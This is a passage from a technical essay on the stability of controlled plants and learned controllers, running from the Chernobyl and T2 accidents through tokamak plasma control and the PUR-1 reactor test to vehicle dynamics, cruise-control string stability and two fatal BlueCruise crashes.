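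On the day of the accident the cooling failed. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague call the owners to report a cooling problem, and at 1:33 pm the vessel burst. The reactor had a rated working pressure of 600 pounds per square inch (41 bar). Its relief disc was set to open at 400 (28 bar) but could not release the pressure fast enough. The Board estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 1,400 pounds of TNT.

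Laboratory tests for the Board found a second reaction, between the sodium and the solvent, that started at about 199°C and released far more energy. The normal procedure therefore started cooling only 17 degrees below the onset of this reaction, which T2 had not identified. A model containing only the intended reaction would have given an incorrect bound on the temperature.

Earlier batches had given little warning of the danger. Three of the first ten overheated unexpectedly, and T2 adjusted the procedure. From batch 42, it made the batches a third larger without repeating the chemical analysis. More than 130 of these larger batches then ran without an explosion. A learning program would have recorded them as successes, but they would have given it no data on how the reactor behaves without cooling.

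The reactor's water supply had no backup. The Board's analysis also indicated that a relief device set to open at a much lower pressure might have prevented the explosion, because the solvent would have boiled and carried heat away before the second reaction began. Such a device works without predicting the temperature or relying on the controller.

### Reactivity feedback in a fission reactor

In a fission reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The *reactivity* ρ measures whether each generation of neutrons is larger than the last. It equals (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. Engineers often express it in *pcm*, or hundred-thousandths. At zero reactivity the power is steady, and the reactor is called *critical*.

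*Nuclear Reactor Control* (Reisch, 2007) describes the equations for the neutrons alone as inherently unstable. Commonly used reactors are easier to control because heating changes the reactivity. Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting (the Doppler effect), and hotter water usually reduces reactivity too. When Reisch varied the uncertain parameters of a planned boiling-water reactor in the 1960s, some values made a small disturbance grow, either as an oscillation or as an "avalanche" of neutrons.

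The RBMK, the Soviet reactor design used at Chernobyl, could have positive feedback. Graphite slows the neutrons, which makes fission more likely, and the cooling water absorbs some of them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons and the reactivity rises.

Mercier and Borysenko (2023), in *Technical note*, model the effect with two equations:

n′ = ρn/τ,  ρ′ = α(n)ρn/τ.

Here n is the power as a fraction of the nominal 3,200 megawatts, τ is an effective neutron lifetime, and α(n) is the change in reactivity per unit of power. In a stable reactor α is always negative, so a rise in power reduces the reactivity until the power stops rising.

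For the RBMK before the accident, they assume that losing all the cooling water would add 2,500 pcm, while the Doppler effect removes 1,000 pcm at full power. The first megawatts of power turn water to steam in a way that adds reactivity faster than the Doppler effect removes it. According to their calculation, α is positive below about 762 megawatts and negative above. (They calculate each slope as an average over the preceding step of 160 megawatts, which puts the change of sign slightly too high. Their formula for the reactivity peaks near 700 megawatts.)

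Every critical power level is an equilibrium of this model, but those below the threshold are unstable. There, a slight increase in reactivity makes the power climb past the threshold, and a slight decrease makes it fall to zero. Mercier and Borysenko inject 25 pcm of reactivity at three starting powers. The figures below are calculated from their table of reactivities.

| Starting power | Reactivity just after the injection | Highest reactivity on the way | Final power |
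|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 pcm | about 98 pcm | about 51% |
| 12% | 25 pcm | about 47 pcm | about 41% |
| 50% | 25 pcm | 25 pcm | about 54% |

When the reactor starts at 50% power, the feedback begins to cancel the injection at once, and the power rises by only about 4 percentage points. When it starts at 5%, the feedback first multiplies the injection nearly fourfold, and the power increases tenfold. The reactor also ends at a higher power from 5% than from 12%, so an operator can't assume that a lower starting power leads to a lower final power.

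The model is unstable at low power, but its state stays bounded, as the van der Pol oscillator's does. Above the threshold, it is stable only locally. A reactor starting there settles at a new power after a negative injection only if the injection is small. Mercier and Borysenko state the result without this limit, but the limit follows from their figures. At 30% power, an injection of −15 pcm takes the reactor through the unstable range and down to zero, because the feedback can add back only about 10 pcm as the power falls.

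They say the model can only give qualitative behaviour, and its speed shows why. A reactor is controllable because a small fraction of its neutrons appears seconds after fission instead of immediately. Data on these *delayed neutrons* for Purdue University's research reactor imply that a reactivity of 98 pcm would make the power grow by 1 to 2% a second. The power at Chernobyl grew about a hundred times as fast.

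### Two accounts of Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident on 26 April 1986 happened during a test of whether a turbine could keep supplying electricity to the plant as it slowed down. Stein, relying on a 1986 seminar about the accident, describes it as a failure of control. The operators and the control system had moved the reactor into a state from which they could not recover it, even though nothing had broken.

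The reactor was at about 700 megawatts, ready for the test, when an operator switched to different neutron detectors and did not engage the automatic power control. The power fell to 30 megawatts. Operators brought it back to 200 by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons. Too much feedwater then removed the steam from the core and lowered its reactivity. The operators withdrew more rods to compensate, until only six to eight were left in the core. They also disabled several automatic shutdown signals.

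When the test began and steam to the turbine was cut off, steam built up in the core. The automatic control drove in all three of its available rod groups at maximum speed, but the power kept rising, to an estimated 300,000 megawatts. Stein estimated a growth rate of between 1.5 and 2 per second from the final rise, so the power doubled about every 0.4 seconds.

That instability is slow by the standards of aircraft, and Stein compared it to balancing a ten-foot stick, which people find easy. But the rods needed about 18 seconds to travel the full height of the core, while at Stein's growth rate the power would rise from 200 to 300,000 megawatts in four to five seconds. On this account, the reactor had left the region from which its actuators could bring it back.

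*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, revised the earlier account of the accident after more information had emerged about the control rods. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing section, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, there was a column of water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so inserting a rod to reduce reactivity first increased it at the bottom of the core. Engineers had measured this effect in 1983 at another RBMK reactor, at Ignalina in Lithuania.

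Faster rods would have enlarged the region of attraction if the only problem had been slowness. But if the rods first push the wrong way, the emergency shutdown can itself start the surge. In the small plant with an action of at most 2 and no disturbance, the controller can recover from any deviation below 10. That limit falls to about 6.7 if the controller's first push is in the wrong direction.

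The two accounts also disagree about blame. Stein writes that operating policy allowed sustained operation only above 700 megawatts, and that automatic shutdown would have saved the plant if the operators had not disabled it. The 1992 report found that the operating instructions had contained no such limit, and it attributed much more of the accident to the design. Its evidence is later and more complete, and it also weakens Stein's second claim, because an automatic shutdown would have used the same rods. His explanation of the growth rate and the limited rod speed still stands. Engineers later addressed both problems in the remaining RBMKs by altering the rods, making them faster and reducing the effect of steam on reactivity.

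The two-equation model would have greatly underestimated the power surge. With the delayed-neutron data for Purdue's reactor, a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second requires a reactivity of more than 600 pcm. For an injection of that size at 200 megawatts, Mercier and Borysenko's formulas give a final power near 130% of nominal, whereas the estimated peak was about 100 times nominal. The model assumes that the Doppler effect follows the power instantly, but in a real reactor the fuel has to heat up first, and in a fast surge the power can overshoot enormously before it does.

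The operators' data had a similar fault. Mercier and Borysenko quote Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, who wrote that the plant's safety department measured the effect of power on reactivity near full power, where it was negative. Operators used these results in their everyday work. A learned controller trained on the same measurements would have treated the reactor as stable, and its training error would not have revealed the problem.

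### Learned control of an unstable plasma

A fusion reactor joins light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. The most common experimental type, the *tokamak*, uses a magnetic field to hold a ring of hot, electrically charged gas called a plasma. The plasma contains very little fuel and stops reacting when it cools, so a loss of control cannot cause a power surge like Chernobyl's. It can still damage the machine. The plasma may touch the wall and melt its surface, and the collapse of the plasma's electric current exerts large forces on the vessel.

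Tokamaks perform better when the plasma's cross-section is taller than it is wide. Coils above and below stretch the plasma by attracting the current that flows through it. If the plasma drifts upwards, the upper coils pull it more strongly and the lower coils more weakly, so it drifts faster. The moving plasma induces currents in the metal vessel that oppose the motion, but electrical resistance makes them die away within milliseconds. How quickly they die away determines how fast this *vertical instability* grows.

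Near its operating point, the height z of the plasma behaves roughly like

z′ = γz + bu,

where u is the voltage that the controller applies and b its effect on the plasma. With a growth rate γ of 200 per second, for example, a displacement doubles every 3.5 milliseconds. The power supplies limit the voltage, so no controller can recover from a displacement larger than b/γ times the maximum voltage, for the reason given earlier for any unstable linear plant.

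In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to control this instability on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. They trained the network in a physics simulation, then fixed its weights. On the machine, it read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. At the growth rate in the example, the network can make 35 corrections before a displacement doubles.

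A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed it over to the network at a set time. The network then kept the plasma's current, position and shape near their targets. In one experiment, it maintained two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for the whole control period of 200 milliseconds. During training, a simulated run ended with a large penalty if it reached an undesirable state. This trained the network to avoid such states, but nobody proved that it would.

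This is the strongest evidence described here that a learned controller can stabilize a plant that is unstable without control. The 200 milliseconds included 2,000 control steps and dozens of doubling times, which gave an unstable loop more than enough time to diverge. The result does not show how often such a network fails over thousands of hours.

Later work moved to other machines and instabilities. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a neural network controlled the heating beams' power and the plasma's shape in the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. It aimed to keep the predicted risk of a tearing instability below a threshold. In a tearing instability, the magnetic field lines break and reconnect. A second neural network predicted the risk, so the threshold protected the plasma only to the extent that those predictions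 were accurate. Researchers on China's HL-3 tokamak reported in 2024 that a controller trained on a learned model of the machine had followed targets for 400 milliseconds.

In 2025, Allen Wang and colleagues reported experiments on TCV that used learning to plan the shutdown of a plasma, which can become unstable during this phase. They fitted a model that combined physics with a neural network, and used it to compute in advance how the current and shape should change. The existing controllers handled the fast stabilisation.

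### The remote test at Purdue

The best-documented recent case in fission is PUR-1, a small teaching and research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. On 13 July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced that a team in Idaho had adjusted the reactor's power remotely and automatically (*Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, 2026). The control loop connected the reactor, computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia. The system moved an auxiliary rod to reduce small fluctuations in power, without anyone on site moving a control rod by hand. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, described it as a first for the United States.

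According to Idaho National Laboratory, the team first used an ordinary digital control loop and then added a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The announcement omits the test's date and duration, the size of the power changes, what the model measured, and how the team trained it.

Purdue is more cautious about machine learning in its own description of the system. In *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, Theos, Lau and colleagues (August 2026) describe a *digital twin*, a set of models that runs alongside the reactor and updates itself from its measurements. They list three ways of controlling the auxiliary rod, which are reinforcement learning, model predictive control and a PID controller, the standard industrial rule, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They show control results only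 for PID and predictive control, so the claim that a reinforcement learning model took part in a live loop rests on Idaho's announcement.

In a March 2026 presentation, Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the Purdue work, described a semi-autonomous design that gives machine learning another role. Rules first limit the possible actions, and a neural network forecasts how the reactor would respond to each one. A scoring system then rules out every action forecast to exceed a safety limit and chooses among the rest, so the final check is only as accurate as the forecast.

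The team could try such methods on a real reactor because the twin cannot move any of PUR-1's three control rods and can change the reactivity only slightly. It receives measurements from the reactor's control system through a one-way link and sends commands only to a separate test rig in the pool. The rig changes the reactivity by moving a rod containing indium foils. For predictive control, Theos and colleagues describe limits on the reactor's power, how fast the power may change and how much reactivity the rod may add.

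The reactor also responds slowly. If the rod added 50 pcm, the delayed-neutron data in the paper imply that the power would take about a minute and a half to double. The twin updates once a second, and encrypted communication adds about 0.4 seconds, so the loop has plenty of time to respond. These delays would be far too long for a plasma, and they are close to the doubling time of the Chernobyl surge.

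The twin is not accurate enough to replace a physical limit. Its power predictions differed from the measurements by 9.2% on average over two cycles from shutdown to 65% power and back. Theos and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in calibrating the rods' effects and errors passed from one model to the next. They also warn that models trained on past or simulated data become unreliable when the reactor moves outside the conditions covered by that data.

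Lost messages are another problem for remote control. When measurements stop arriving, an estimator predicts the reactor's state from a model, and a PID controller can use these predictions until measurements resume. The loop then runs without feedback from the real reactor, as it does when a learned controller carries out a long chunk of actions. This is acceptable for a slow, stable plant with a weak rod, but in an unstable reactor the error would keep growing until measurements resumed.

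### A chemical plant and simulated reactors

The longest well-known run of a learned controller in a chemical plant took place in Japan. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR used reinforcement learning to run a distillation column for 35 days in January and February 2022. The program set valves to keep liquid levels and product quality within limits while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic control worked poorly. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently in 2023 after about another year of use.

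That is far longer than any of the plasma experiments. But a distillation column separates liquids by boiling them and has no self-heating reaction, so success there is weak evidence about a vessel like T2's. The plant also kept its ordinary control system and its operators.

| Plant | What the learned part did | Reported duration | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV tokamak | set the voltages of 19 coils | 200 milliseconds with two plasmas | a conventional controller started the pulse, and a plasma holds little fuel |
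| DIII-D tokamak | adjusted heating power and plasma shape | part of a pulse lasting seconds | other controllers ran the rest of the machine |
| Distillation column, Japan | set valves | 35 days, then permanent use | the ordinary control system and operators, and no self-heating reaction |
| PUR-1 | took part in moving an auxiliary rod | none announced | separate control rods and safety system |

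Most learned controllers for fission reactors have run only in simulation. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns reactors small enough to serve a remote site, where automatic control could reduce staffing costs. It explains that detailed simulation takes a lot of computation, so studies generally use one of two simpler models. *Point kinetics* treats the whole core as having one neutron population. *Multi-point kinetics* divides the core into a small number of linked regions, each with its own neutron population. One such model of a Canadian CANDU reactor has 14 regions. A controller trained on point kinetics never encounters a power surge in one part of the core, because the model does not divide the core into regions. A multi-point model can represent a surge in one region, but not differences within a region.

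A good score in simulation also depends on what the controller is compared with. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) tests a learned model on changes of reactor power. In 95% of cases its error was at most 1.3%, compared with about 22% for a PID controller with one fixed setting. Such a controller is a weak baseline because the effect of a control rod varies with its position. A deeply inserted rod has little effect left, and the study finds that no proportional controller can compensate for this in large power reductions. The percentages measure how closely the power reached its target, but a safety limit depends on the worst case, which they do not show.

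Other designs keep the learned controller away from fast changes. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to supervise a planned reactor cooled by molten salt, taking the condition of the equipment into account. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) trains a controller to imitate a predictive controller that is slower to compute. The reactor in that study is a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor, and its output has to follow demand.

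In that study, the reactor's power and control rods respond quickly, while xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, and the iodine from which it forms build up and decay over hours. The controller looks 30 minutes ahead and recommends how a human operator should change the amount of boron, another neutron absorber, in the cooling water. Xenon barely reacts to rapid changes in power over such a period, which makes the problem easier to learn. But it also means a mistake can take hours to show, so a test has to last much longer than the controller's forecast to establish whether the state stays bounded.

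Purdue's project also includes a simulated microreactor, the sodium-cooled VSLLIM, which would produce between 1 and 10 megawatts of heat. The design published by ISNPS, a research institute at the University of New Mexico, has groups of control rods for normal operation and a separate assembly of 19 rods for emergency shutdown. If a learned program mishandled the control rods, the emergency assembly would still be available.

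### Independent shutdown and the regulators

Engineers do not normally rely on a controller alone to keep a reactor safe. They add a shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the reaction. This system does not have to regulate the reactor, so its rule can be as simple as dropping the rods if the power exceeds 110%. If the shutdown system works, safety can be proved without assumptions about the learned controller, which may take any action its actuators allow.

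As with a fallback controller, the shutdown limit has to lie well inside the region from which shutdown still works. Suppose the 48-kilowatt tank has a second cooling system that takes four minutes to start. After a complete loss of cooling, the temperature in the model would become infinite 5.6 minutes after the tank passed 28.5 degrees above its coolant. If the second system were triggered at 28.5 degrees, it would start before then, but the tank would already be about 48 degrees above its coolant and its reaction would be producing nearly a megawatt. If it were triggered at 10 degrees, the tank would have reached only 14 degrees when it started.

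US rules for nuclear power plants, written decades before learned controllers, already require much of this arrangement. The General Design Criteria, part of the federal regulations, require protection systems to be separate enough from control systems that adequate protection remains if the controls fail. The protection system must also keep the fuel within its limits after a single malfunction of the control system, such as an accidental withdrawal of rods. Another criterion requires the physics of the core to counteract a rapid increase in reactivity while the reactor is producing power, a condition the RBMK did not meet at low power.

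A protection system can look independent on a diagram without being so in practice. At Chernobyl, operators could disable shutdown signals, and the emergency rods shared the control rods' flaw. At T2, the relief disc was independent of the cooling water, but it was too small and set to burst at too high a pressure for a reaction that nobody had anticipated. A learned controller can also weaken protection indirectly if operators rely on its readings or forecasts to decide whether to shut down.

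In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States advise developers to consider both how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without human control. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for artificial intelligence similarly ranks systems by autonomy, from tools that inform a human to machines that make decisions unsupervised. Under both approaches, a program that recommends a change in boron to an operator needs less evidence than one that moves a control rod.

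The commission has also published research by Purdue on whether machine learning can tell normal from abnormal cybersecurity conditions in a reactor, as described in Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*. A false alarm or a missed attack is a problem, but the program only monitors and does not itself move anything.

Idaho National Laboratory says that its approach in the PUR-1 test fits the commission's requirements because it works "alongside, not in place of" the reactor's safety controls. The test therefore did not assess whether a learned controller could perform a safety function. A developer who wanted to use one for that purpose would have to show that it shuts the reactor down when needed, including in conditions that its training data do not cover.

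## Loss of control in autonomous vehicles

A nuclear plant's shutdown system can end a power surge by dropping rods into the core, but a moving car has no equivalent. Braking relies on the same tyres as steering, and a car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind. The controller therefore has to keep the car under control until it stops. The meaning of "under control" depends on which quantities the state includes.

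### The state of a moving car

Engineers who study steering usually describe the car by four numbers:

- the *lateral error* e, its sideways distance from the intended path
- the *heading error* ψ, the angle between the direction of its nose and the path
- the *sideslip* β, the angle between the direction of its nose and the direction in which it is moving
- the *yaw rate* r, how fast it turns about its vertical axis.

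The first two are relative to the path, so they can stay bounded while the car's position grows. On a straight road at speed v, and for small angles,

e′ = v(ψ + β),  ψ′ = r.

Errors in a car's heading and lateral position do not correct themselves. At 30 metres per second, a heading error of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) moves the car sideways at 0.3 metres per second. A car 1.9 metres wide that starts in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane crosses the lane edge in about three seconds. Every car therefore needs feedback to stay in its lane, even if its sideslip and yaw rate settle by themselves.

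### The critical speed of an oversteering car

Whether sideslip and yaw rate do settle depends on the tyres. The *single-track model*, often called the bicycle model, merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Let m be the car's mass, I its resistance to turning about the vertical axis, and a and b the distances from its centre of mass to the front and rear axles. The wheelbase L is a + b. If F_f and F_r are the sideways forces at the two axles,

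m v(β′ + r) = F_f + F_r,  I r′ = aF_f − bF_r.

At small angles, each force is proportional to the *slip angle*, the angle between the direction in which the wheel points and the direction in which it moves:

F_f = C_f(δ − β − ar/v),  F_r = C_r(−β + br/v).

Here δ is the steering angle, and C_f and C_r are the stiffnesses of the front and rear tyres. With the steering held straight, this is a linear loop in β and r. In continuous time, such a loop is stable if its two eigenvalues have a negative sum and a positive product. The sum is always negative here. The product is

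C_f C_r L²/(m I v²) − (aC_f − bC_r)/I.

If aC_f is no larger than bC_r, the product is positive at every speed. Otherwise it falls as the car goes faster and eventually becomes negative.

Engineers usually express the balance between the axles as the *understeer gradient*,

K = mg(bC_r − aC_f)/(L C_f C_r).

K is the extra steering angle a driver needs to hold a bend, per g of sideways acceleration (1 g is 9.81 metres per second squared). A car with negative K needs less steering as it goes faster, and engineers say that it *oversteers*. Substituting K into the product gives the critical speed:

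v² = gL/|K|.

For a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and K = −0.02 radians per g, the critical speed is about 36 metres per second, or 131 kilometres per hour. At that speed the car would hold a gentle bend with no steering angle. Above it, the car is open-loop unstable.

Just above the critical speed, the instability is mild enough that an attentive driver or a reasonably fast controller could keep the car straight. Suppose the car weighs 1.5 tonnes and has its centre of mass midway between the axles, with I = 2,500 kg m² and C_r = 100,000 newtons per radian. At 40 metres per second, a deviation doubles about every 1.7 seconds, much more slowly than the tilt of a one-metre stick balanced on the hand. At 50 metres per second, the deviation doubles every 0.6 seconds.

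Manufacturers avoid the problem by building cars that understeer, for which K is positive and no critical speed exists. But a heavy load at the back or soft rear tyres can make K negative. A controller trained on the car as it left the factory is then controlling a car with different dynamics.

### When the tyres saturate

A tyre's sideways force stops growing once its slip angle reaches several degrees. The maximum force is about μ times the load on the tyre, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The table shows the effect of this limit at 30 metres per second for typical values of μ.

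| Surface | μ | Largest acceleration, m/s² | Tightest possible bend | Shortest stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry asphalt | 0.9 | 8.8 | 102 m | 51 m |
| wet asphalt | 0.5 | 4.9 | 183 m | 92 m |
| ice | 0.1 | 1.0 | 917 m | 459 m |

Tyre grip limits how sharply a car can turn, much as maximum coolant flow limits how fast a reactor can be cooled. At this speed, a bend with a radius of 150 metres requires a lateral acceleration of 6 metres per second squared, which is 1.1 more than the tyres can provide on a wet road. If a planner chooses such a bend, no steering rule can keep the car on the path. The car drifts 0.85 metres off its path and reaches the lane edge in about 1.2 seconds.

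A car runs wide when its front tyres saturate and can spin when its rear tyres do. Once the rear tyres saturate, a change in slip angle no longer changes their force, so C_r is effectively zero for small deviations. The product of the eigenvalues is then −aC_f/I, which is negative at any speed, so even a car that understeers in normal driving becomes unstable. If its front tyres still have a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per radian, a deviation at 30 metres per second doubles about every 0.13 seconds, nearly as fast as in the X-29 aircraft.

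A driver can stop a spin by turning the front wheels into the slide, so that their force opposes the rotation. This works only while the front tyres have enough grip and the steering has enough travel and speed. These limits set the edge of the region of attraction, which is smaller on ice. *Electronic stability control*, which the United States has required on new cars since the 2012 model year, adds another actuator by braking individual wheels to turn the car back. A learned steering program in a modern car usually has this conventional control loop underneath it.

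If all four tyres slide, the car continues almost straight ahead, even if the road bends. At 30 metres per second in a bend with a radius of 200 metres, it would be 0.85 metres off its path after 0.6 seconds. The car truly diverges from its path, but only until friction stops it, which takes 92 metres on a wet road. The skid ends by itself, as a reaction does when the tank runs out of reactant, but usually too late to save the vehicle.

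### Drifting on purpose

In a controlled drift, the driver deliberately saturates the rear tyres and holds the car at a large sideslip, often 30 degrees or more, while it follows the intended curve. Sideslip and yaw rate stay constant, so the drift is a rest point of the car's equations. This rest point is unstable, for the reason above, so the driver or controller must continuously correct steering and throttle.

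The region of attraction depends on the controller as well as the vehicle, so a controller that can drift may recover from slides that an ordinary controller cannot. Ordinary stability software would treat such slides as a loss of control. A fixed limit on sideslip is therefore a conservative estimate of the region's true boundary.

Learned models have already controlled full-sized cars while drifting. In 2023 Franck Djeumou and three colleagues described a Toyota Supra that drifted along set paths at up to 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second). They trained a neural model of the tyres on less than three minutes of driving, then used it in a predictive controller. The car followed its paths about four times as accurately as it did with a standard tyre formula. A year later, Djeumou and others used one learned model for both the Supra and a Lexus, across different tyres and road conditions.

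In 2019, Nathan Spielberg and colleagues at Stanford University tested a neural network model of a whole car near the car's friction limit. The network performed better than a physical model in the same control scheme. Trained on data from dry roads and snow, it also adjusted its predictions to the surface without a separate estimate of friction.

In all three projects, the network predicted the car's motion or its tyre forces, and a conventional control scheme chose the actions. Policies trained entirely by reinforcement learning have mostly raced in simulation. Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy, for example, beat leading human players of a racing video game in 2022. A learning program can repeatedly explore the limit of tyre grip in a game because it can restart after a spin. This is useful for training, but provides little evidence of how the policy would handle real tyres.

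Proofs cover much gentler driving. In the path-tracking example that Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified, the vehicle moves at 2 metres per second, and its state leaves out sideslip and yaw rate. Following its circular path requires a sideways acceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared, about a twentieth of what dry tyres allow. Even at the largest steering angle, 40 degrees, the one-metre-long vehicle would need about 3.4 metres per second squared. Leaving out tyre slip is therefore reasonable on dry ground at that speed. But sideways acceleration grows with the square of the speed, and at the largest steering angle it would reach the dry limit at just over 3 metres per second. A certificate for motorway driving would need at least sideslip and yaw rate in the state, a saturating tyre model and a range of values for the friction coefficient μ.

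### Errors that grow along a line of cars

A car can also be stable by itself and still make the traffic behind it unstable. Suppose each car in a line is controlled to keep a set gap to the one ahead, and its gap error is 1.1 times that of the car ahead. The error is 2.6 times as large after ten cars and about 13,800 times as large after 100. If the first error is 1 metre and the gaps are 30 metres, the model predicts a collision at the 36th car. The state of the small plant under u = −0.1x grows by the same factors, but with each time step instead of each car.

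Each car's error is bounded, so the errors in any line of a given length are bounded too. *String stability* also requires that disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car. The review *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) defines it for an endless line or a closed ring. *Integrated Longitudinal and Lateral Control for High-Speed Platooning of Articulated Vehicles* (2026) uses the common test that the ratio of consecutive cars' errors must be at most 1 at every oscillation frequency.

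The test gives a simple rule for *adaptive cruise control*, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. A common model is

acceleration = k₁(gap − s₀ − Tv) + k₂(speed of the car ahead − v),

where s₀ is the gap at standstill and T is the desired time gap in seconds. If the speed of the car ahead oscillates at frequency ω, the follower's speed oscillates with an amplitude multiplied by G, where

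G² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²).

G is at most 1 at every frequency exactly when

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

A car that keeps a constant distance in metres has T = 0, so it fails regardless of its gains. It can pass only if it receives information from other cars, usually by radio.

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) gives an unstable example with T = 1.5 seconds and both gains at 0.2. The left-hand side is then only 1.05. Without sensor delay, the formula gives a largest G of 1.12, for oscillations with a period of about 21 seconds. Raising T to 2.4 seconds would make the system stable, but that is longer than the 0.8 to 2.2 seconds in the international standard for these systems. Raising k₂ to 0.6 would also work, but the car would react more sharply to every change of speed ahead.

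Gunter and colleagues tested seven car models from 2018, by two manufacturers, over more than 1,200 miles. The mathematical model they fitted to each one was string unstable. In a further test, seven identical cars followed a leader that slowed by 6 miles per hour. The drop in speed grew to 25 miles per hour at the last car, whose cruise control then switched off. Korbmacher and colleagues give 19 miles per hour for the same test. By either figure, the drop grew by about 20% per car.

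Other tests from that period mostly gave similar results. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2020 test in which five cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react and amplified disturbances. In a 2019 test over almost 500 kilometres of public road, lines of more than three or four automated cars became so unstable that they risked collisions. Longer time gaps helped in some tests. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude in their review that commercial systems are not string stable because manufacturers put comfort first. But their evidence on particular cars is at least five years old, and manufacturers may have changed their software since.

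Human drivers may do better than theory predicts. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) found no growing wave in a test with 25 human-driven cars in Hefei, China, whereas a simulated line of cars with commercial cruise control produced one. The comparison is uneven because it sets a test with real cars against a simulation, which was based on Gunter and colleagues' measurements. The Hefei result also conflicts with a well-known 2008 Japanese experiment, in which 22 human drivers on a ring road created a traffic jam with no outside cause.

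A yes-or-no stability test also doesn't show how fast errors grow. *NOVA* (2026) derives a car-following formula from data, with a gain of 1.0065 per car for waves that last 90 seconds. A line of cars with this gain fails the test, but the wave grows by only 14% over 20 cars and takes more than 100 cars to double. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) accepts some growth in exchange for short gaps. It simulates 30 cars to find how long a line can be before the growth reaches a physical limit. This approach is sensible for short convoys but gives no guarantee for longer ones.

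The choice of norm also matters, because collisions depend on the largest error, while the frequency test limits the total squared error over time. An error of 2 metres for one second has the same total squared error as an error of 1 metre for four seconds. *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons* (2025) points out that its simulated line of vehicles passes the frequency test but may not pass a test for the largest error.

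### Learned controllers that damp traffic waves

A few well-controlled cars can damp waves along a whole line of traffic. If nine cars each multiply a wave by 1.1, they make it 2.36 times as large. A tenth car that passes on only 40% of the wave reduces it to 0.94 times its original size. That car needs a larger gap in front to absorb the wave, and other drivers may change lanes into the gap.

*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a test of this idea in which one automated car among 22 on a ring road removed a wave that had formed in human traffic. Open roads are harder because other drivers can cut in, but during a test with 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville, one vehicle smoothed the speeds of the traffic around it. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect, measured with roadside cameras.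 The vehicle's controller was a formula its designers had written, not a learned policy.

Researchers have also trained policies to save fuel by smoothing waves. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places learned controllers in a small share of the vehicles in a simulation built on recorded motorway journeys. Korbmacher and colleagues report that another group tested a reinforcement learning controller in the Nashville fleet, and that it improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves. This is weaker evidence than a ring test, because an open motorway never repeats the same traffic with and without the controller. An average improvement in traffic also does not show that the learned controller is string stable.

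### A stable car that hits a stopped one

A car can keep all the dynamic states above within tight bounds, holding its lane and speed without sliding or spinning, and still drive into a stationary truck. This happens when the distance to the truck is either missing from the state or wrong in the controller's estimate.

Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, a system that steers and sets the speed while the driver supervises, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph struck a Honda stopped in its lane. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into another stopped car. In both crashes, the Ford stayed in its lane at a steady speed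 for the last five seconds before impact, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

If the state includes the gap to the obstacle, these crashes are failures of safety that an engineer can calculate. As with the robot and the wall, a car at speed v with maximum deceleration d must be at least v²/(2d) from a stationary obstacle to stop in time. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the Philadelphia Ford needed about 65 metres. Its recorder shows the stationary Hyundai as a detected vehicle only in the last 0.4 seconds, at a distance of 15 metres. Full braking from there would have reduced the impact speed only from 32 to about 28 metres per second.

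The controller's estimate contained no stationary car until the last moment, so the error in the estimated gap was larger than ordinary sensor noise. A proof that the loop is stable under measurement errors of half a metre would have been correct but would not have covered this case.

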